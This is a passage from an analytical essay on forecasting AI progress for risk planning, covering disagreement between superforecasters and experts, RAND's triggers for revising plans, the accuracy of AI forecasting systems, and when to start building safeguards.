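| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | above 50% | divided, some much more sceptical |

RE-Bench had little effect on the forecasts because many forecasters already expected AI to master it by 2027. One forecaster also doubted that it tests open-ended planning, which is very important in real research. The month-long projects would remove most of the disagreement between the groups, but only because the superforecasters would move toward the experts. The experts' median rose by half a point, too small a change to be meaningful in a group of eight.

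An indicator should also change minds when the result doesn't appear. If the superforecasters gave the month-long result a 25% chance, their estimate without it would have to be

$$\frac{0.08-0.25\times 0.18}{1-0.25}\approx 4.7\%$$

so a failure to see it by the deadline should nearly halve their estimate. As with the biology survey, this treats a group's medians as one person's beliefs.

None of these results would show how dangerous a tripling would be. METR's survey covered four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For each event, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher estimates when assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap between them remained. Many superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention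 to prevent such outcomes. A test of research skill can't show whether they are right, so planners need separate indicators of AI's effects.

RAND's researchers suggest two triggers for abandoning plans that assume slow progress. One is AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks on their own. This has arguably happened for well-specified projects, since agents had built a web browser and a C compiler by March 2026. The other is AI systems automating more than half of AI research, which only AI companies can measure well. A planner who adopts such triggers should decide in advance how to respond, because she may otherwise explain a trigger away when it occurs.

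### AI systems as forecasters of AI progress

AI forecasters could be a useful extra source of forecasts for a team that has to revise its estimates every few months. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI system can answer the same question after every model release, so a planner can see how far the estimate moves.

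On ordinary questions, these systems are now about as good as the best people. Several have reached statistical parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points a question in Metaculus's summer 2026 contest. That difference was far from statistically significant, though people still took the top four individual places. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points.

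It is unclear whether this skill carries over to unprecedented events, which have no past cases on record. Good Judgment objects that ForecastBench's questions are unlike the emerging risks and sparse-data problems that decision-makers bring to the company.

Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year so far. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of the year, and OpenAI solved one in September. Their forecast had a Brier score of 0.90. Adding AI forecasts to human ones won't remove an error that both share, so a planner should apply the same correction for past errors to both.

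Planners also ask conditional questions, such as how much a safeguard would lower the risk if a company adopted it now. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. The specialists Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement and think the systems are still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute is also testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

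For now, it is sensible to treat an AI forecaster's predictions as one input among several and to track its accuracy on questions about AI separately. Its accuracy on elections or sports is weak evidence of how well it will predict dangerous capabilities.

### Preparing without dates

These errors are so large that preparation arguably shouldn't depend on predicted dates at all. RAND's researchers come close to this view. They compare AI with defence planning, where governments prepare for a war or a terrorist attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. Planners would test models often, respond to what they find, and invest in general resilience that is useful whenever the danger arrives, such as fixing old security flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Both would be worth doing even if AI progress stopped.

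The main objection is that safeguards take time. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but if the safeguard takes seven and a half months to build, people will be exposed to that ability in the meantime. OpenAI's own case for resilience also depends on timing. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a brief "defender's window" in which people who protect computer systems can find and fix weaknesses before strong hacking tools become widely available. Planning for that window requires some idea of how long it will last.

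A test is the better guide for when a company should switch on an existing safeguard or hold back a release. But the team needs a forecast to decide when to start building anything that takes a long time. General resilience requires neither, as long as it is cheap enough to be worth having anyway.

The corrected forecast gives the team that was told "three years" about an 11% chance that the ability will arrive within seven and a half months, before a safeguard begun today would be ready. If being late would be nine times as bad as starting too early, the team should start whenever that chance is above 10%, so it should start now. If it had taken the original forecast at face value, it would have waited more than two years.
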